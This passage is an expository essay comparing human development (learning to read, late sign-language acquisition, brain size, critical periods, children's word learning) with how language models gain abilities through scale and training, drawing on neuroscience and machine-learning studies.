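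In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky considered the distance between their brain designs tiny compared with the distance to a chimpanzee. He was inferring similar abilities from similar designs, and the newborn example is a reason to be wary of that inference. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

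Both could be right, since two people whose brains differ only slightly in design may differ greatly in what they can do. Einstein could work out general relativity, and most people could not, however much they were prompted. A LessWrong user, bob unwin9, granted that Einstein and most people would share abilities such as learning a native language and understanding other people, but doubted that this extends to deliberate reasoning. The best reasoners may depend on skills that their culture developed over a long time. If so, ranking brains by design is a poor way to predict what their owners can do.

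### What learning to read changes

Reading is a good test of what experience can add, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region for it. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned in childhood.

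In one part of the experiment, participants received short instructions to do a simple calculation or press a button. When they heard the instructions, the brain regions for calculation and hand movement responded similarly in all groups. When they saw the instructions in writing, the response in those regions ranged from none in illiterate participants to full in good readers. A researcher who tested people only in writing might have concluded, through a failure of elicitation, that the illiterate participants could not calculate.

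Reading was a new ability, and learning it had changed the brain. An area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded more strongly to strings of letters in people who read faster, and reading performance accounted for about 46% of the variation in this response between people. In readers, written sentences also activated the network that handles speech. Learning to read had apparently given an existing language system a new kind of input. The stronger response to writing also appeared in people who had never gone to school, so learning to read as an adult was enough to produce it.

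The same area responded somewhat less to faces in readers than in illiterate people, though the places most responsive to faces responded equally strongly in both groups. We would expect this if reading takes over part of a fixed amount of brain tissue.

Dehaene and colleagues compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned to read, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. To reduce this problem, they compared the illiterate participants with 11 readers of similar social and economic status, and still found the difference in the reading area. Some other differences did not hold up under such checks. Stronger responses to faces and houses elsewhere in the brain seemed to be related to whether people lived in cities or the countryside, whether or not they could read.

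### When a first language comes late

The strongest evidence that human abilities depend on experience comes from deaf people who grew up with almost no language because they could not hear speech and nobody around them signed. *Argument ordering in simple sentences* (Miles, Hatrak and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 adults who had first encountered American Sign Language (ASL) between the ages of 9 and 21, and had used it for at least eight years, with 17 who had signed from birth.

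Everyone described pictures of simple events, such as a girl eating a cookie. ASL normally puts the person acting first, then the action, then its object.

| Share of responses | Late first language | Signing from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Person before action, in events with no object | 69% | 100% |
| Thing before action, as in "girl cookie eat" | 21% | 0% |
| Followed the sentence pattern that the experimenters had just shown | 32% | 81% |

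One late signer produced both "cookie eat girl" and "boy read book". As a group, the late signers never settled on the basic word order that young children pick up as soon as they form full sentences. The damage was selective. In another study, these and similar participants estimated quantities about as well as people who had signed from birth. However, Miles and colleagues did not match the groups, and nine of the late signers had grown up abroad with little or no education or special services, so they had missed more than language.

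Lack of language also seems to affect the brain physically. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* (Cheng, Roth and colleagues, 2023) examined 22 deaf adults who first encountered ASL between birth and age 14. Several regions that process language were thinner or smaller the later a person had started. *Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity* (Cheng, Roth and colleagues, 2019) described three people who had no language until the ages of 13, 14 and 21. In all three, including a man who had been signing for 30 years, a bundle of fibres that links language areas at the front and side of the brain differed from that of people with early language. Deafness alone probably does not explain this, because deaf people who had signed from birth resembled hearing people.

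These samples are small and the evidence is correlational. If the findings are right, they support the analogy by showing that children with similar brains at birth can end up with very different abilities because of what they experience. They would also weaken it, because experience appears to shape the brain's connections. The adults may therefore no longer have brains with the same configuration, whereas a transformer trained on poor data keeps every layer and connection it started with.

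### Bigger brains and better pupils

Model size also has a counterpart in biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2009 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. The weight of primate brains increases roughly in proportion to their number of neurons. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, so by her estimate a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, compared with 1.5 kilograms for a human brain.

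On this account, humans got much of their ability from having a larger version of a brain design shared with other species, just as GPT-3 got much of its ability from being a larger version of GPT-2. The design still mattered, because it determined how much a species could gain from a heavier brain. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that loss fell more slowly for LSTMs than for transformers as computation increased.

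But a count of neurons doesn't measure how they are connected. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and their cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as the human cortex. Humans may also differ from other primates in their wiring. The 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues cites a comparison in which the fibre bundle affected by language deprivation was stronger on the left side in humans but not in macaques. Size may therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between species.

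Culture is another possible explanation. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as following a pointing gesture or learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which give them access to their group's knowledge.

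The tests may have favoured the children, who were tested by humans and had lived among humans for more than two years. Still, upbringing cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk. A learner needs both the experience and a brain that can use it. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. Transformers trained on bursty data gained the ability to learn from their prompt, but recurrent networks did not.

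### The order in which skills appear

Children acquire grammar in a fairly fixed order. If language models followed the same order, a skill missing from a small model might be one that comes later. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested whether they do, using 48 networks of the 12-layer GPT-2 design that differed only in their random seed. They trained the networks on Wikipedia articles and gave them 96 tests every 100 training steps. Most tests checked whether a network gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one.

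The networks tended to learn the skills in the same order as one another, with an average correlation of 0.74. Evanson and colleagues compared them with children using recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to almost six years. They could match only three skills: simple sentences, questions with words such as "what", and relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". Children learn them in that order, and so did 46 of the 48 networks, compared with the eight expected if the order were random.

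The result is less impressive than it sounds. All 48 networks were trained on the same text, so their agreement shows that the seed hardly matters, but a different text might have produced a different order. Children also had to use a structure spontaneously, whereas the networks only had to prefer the correct verb form. In "the cat that the ladies feed is hungry", a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are". The networks did no better than chance on relative clauses of this kind, so they were using a shortcut that worked when both nouns were singular or both plural. A larger GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text instead of 181 megabytes, got more than 75% of such cases right, so the small networks' failure was not a limit of the GPT-2 family.

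Later work suggests that the order in which models learn skills depends on their training data. A short online comment, *Are there convergently-ordered developmental milestones for AI?*, had supposed that language models learn syntax before meaning. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found instead that models began to distinguish verb meanings while their syntax scores were still near chance. The gap was widest in models trained on speech addressed to children, while the two skills developed more closely together in models trained on written text.

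The resemblance to children nearly disappears for individual words. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tried to predict the age at which children learn each word from its frequency, concreteness and word class. Adding the order in which models learned the words did not improve the prediction. In the same paper, models trained on the language around one child were slightly better than chance at picking out the words that child could say, but counting how often each word occurred worked better.

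### Learning a second language late

Adults usually find it harder than children to pick up a second language by living among its speakers, but they rarely forget their first, whereas young children can lose theirs completely. Researchers disagree about whether the brain becomes less flexible because it matures on a biological timetable or because learning itself makes any network rigid. Language models can help separate these explanations because they learn but do not mature biologically.

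Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models of two transformer designs: GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words. Each model was trained on two languages, with 600 million tokens of text per language. Some models alternated between English and either German or Finnish from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others were trained on six passes through the German or Finnish text before any English, like someone who learns English after emigrating.

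If the models resembled people, those trained on both languages from the start would have ended up with better English than those that finished training on their first language before starting English. They did no better, and often slightly worse. The models trained on one language at a time also forgot almost all of their first language once they stopped training on it. Increasing the training from six passes per language to 48 did not prevent this forgetting.

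Constantinescu and colleagues then imitated a loss of flexibility by adding a penalty when the second language began:

loss = loss on the second language + λ · penalty for changing the weights

The penalty is greatest for the weights that mattered most to the first language. When λ, the strength of the penalty, is zero, training goes on as usual. As λ rose, the models kept more of their first language and learned the second less well, matching both effects seen in humans. Networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in whether they have a critical period, depending on one term in their training.

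The experiment refutes the claim that every successful learner must develop a critical period. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment is only weak evidence that biology causes the critical period in humans, because people may differ from these models in many other ways.

Some of the apparent forgetting may also have been incomplete. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognition models to imitate children adopted by families abroad. They trained each model on French, English or German, then switched abruptly to another of the three. In a model that went from German to French, accuracy on German fell within 4,000 training updates to 25.9%, about what a model gets when it ignores the sound and guesses from the preceding text. Its accuracy on French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

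Models that had learned a language and then lost it relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. The traces of the lost language were mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Replacing those layers with the ones from a model that had never been trained on the language removed the advantage. Adults who left Korea as small children show a similar benefit when they relearn Korean sounds.

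Plantinga and colleagues conclude that ordinary learning can produce critical-period effects without a biological timetable. Their models reproduce the lasting trace of an early language but not the difficulty of learning late, because they learned the second language as well as a model that had started with that language. The paper is therefore compatible with Constantinescu and colleagues' results, which concern how well a model performs, not how quickly it could relearn.

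Neither experiment reproduces the situation of the deaf adults who had no early language. The closest case is a model that Constantinescu and colleagues trained first on Java, a programming language. It later scored higher on English grammar than most of the models that had started with a human language, although such differences may be noise.

### How much language a learner needs

A more serious objection to the analogy is that children learn from far less language than models do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts the amount a child hears by age three at no more than about 30 to 40 million words. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much.

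Frank also found that the two kinds of learner progress differently. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, collected repeatedly between the ages of 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model,

odds that a child says a given word = c · tᵏ

Here t is the child's age, and c depends on the child and the word. If every hour of listening helped equally, k would be 1. The estimates of k for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 24 months would be 12% with k = 1 and 43% with k = 10.6.

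Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to English-speaking children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The corresponding exponent for these models stayed around 1. Their gains were proportional to the increase in data, as scaling laws would predict, while children learned more and more from what they heard.

Giving models visual input does not seem to remove the difference. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained models on video frames paired with speech, recorded in children's daily lives. At age one, children recognised few of the test words, although they already had more hours of experience than the models. Over the following year they improved much more steeply. The paper converts training data into a child's age at a constant rate, which it describes as a first approximation.

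Children's language learning may speed up because their memory and processing improve as their brains mature, or because the words and grammar they already know help them work out new ones. The second explanation doesn't require a maturing brain, and Frank notes that a model might learn to use prior knowledge this way through meta-learning, the kind of training that Lake and Baroni used, but he did not test this. His evidence also comes from what children say, so part of the acceleration could come from getting better at speaking.

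The comparison with human development concerns learnability. A design that needs hundreds of thousands of times more text than a person does may be unable to learn any skill that has little text about it, even if suitable weights exist. For skills with plenty of text, or with answers that a program can check, the inefficiency makes training more expensive and uses more computing power, but it need not prevent a model from learning.

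### Evolution, growth or learning

Comparing word counts is also somewhat unfair to the models, since they start training from random numbers and a child does not. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour depends on circuits that the genome specifies in advance. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. In his view, training an artificial network has to do much of what evolution did for animals.

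This inheritance cannot contain much detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than one gigabyte, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to list, so it can only supply rules for growing them, as Zador also points out. Adopted children learn whatever language surrounds them, so the genome does not contain any particular vocabulary either. Pretraining therefore combines two jobs that are separate in humans. It finds generally useful structure, as evolution did, and it learns words and facts, as a child does.

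Training is less like the growth of a brain, because it changes a network's weights without adding new parts. Cheng and colleagues describe how the cortex first thickens as connections form, then thins as the brain prunes them, and stabilises only at around age 30. Researchers do sometimes describe training in biological terms. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the attention heads of a two-layer transformer came to specialise, and found a very similar course with four random seeds, but this development was also a change in the pattern of the weights.

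For the same reason, a newborn and an adult are a poor analogy for GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 is a separate, larger network, so the nearest biological parallel is a smaller primate and a larger one. DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are much closer to two adults, one of whom has learned to read, because R1-Zero is the same network after further training that made it better at mathematics. Even this parallel is loose, since learning may change the brain's anatomy as well as the strength of its connections.

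In this form, the analogy is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from what one untrained learner cannot do, but it gives no reason to expect training to succeed at any particular task. People can learn to read because the human brain happens to support reading, and a chimpanzee given the same lessons would not learn to read.
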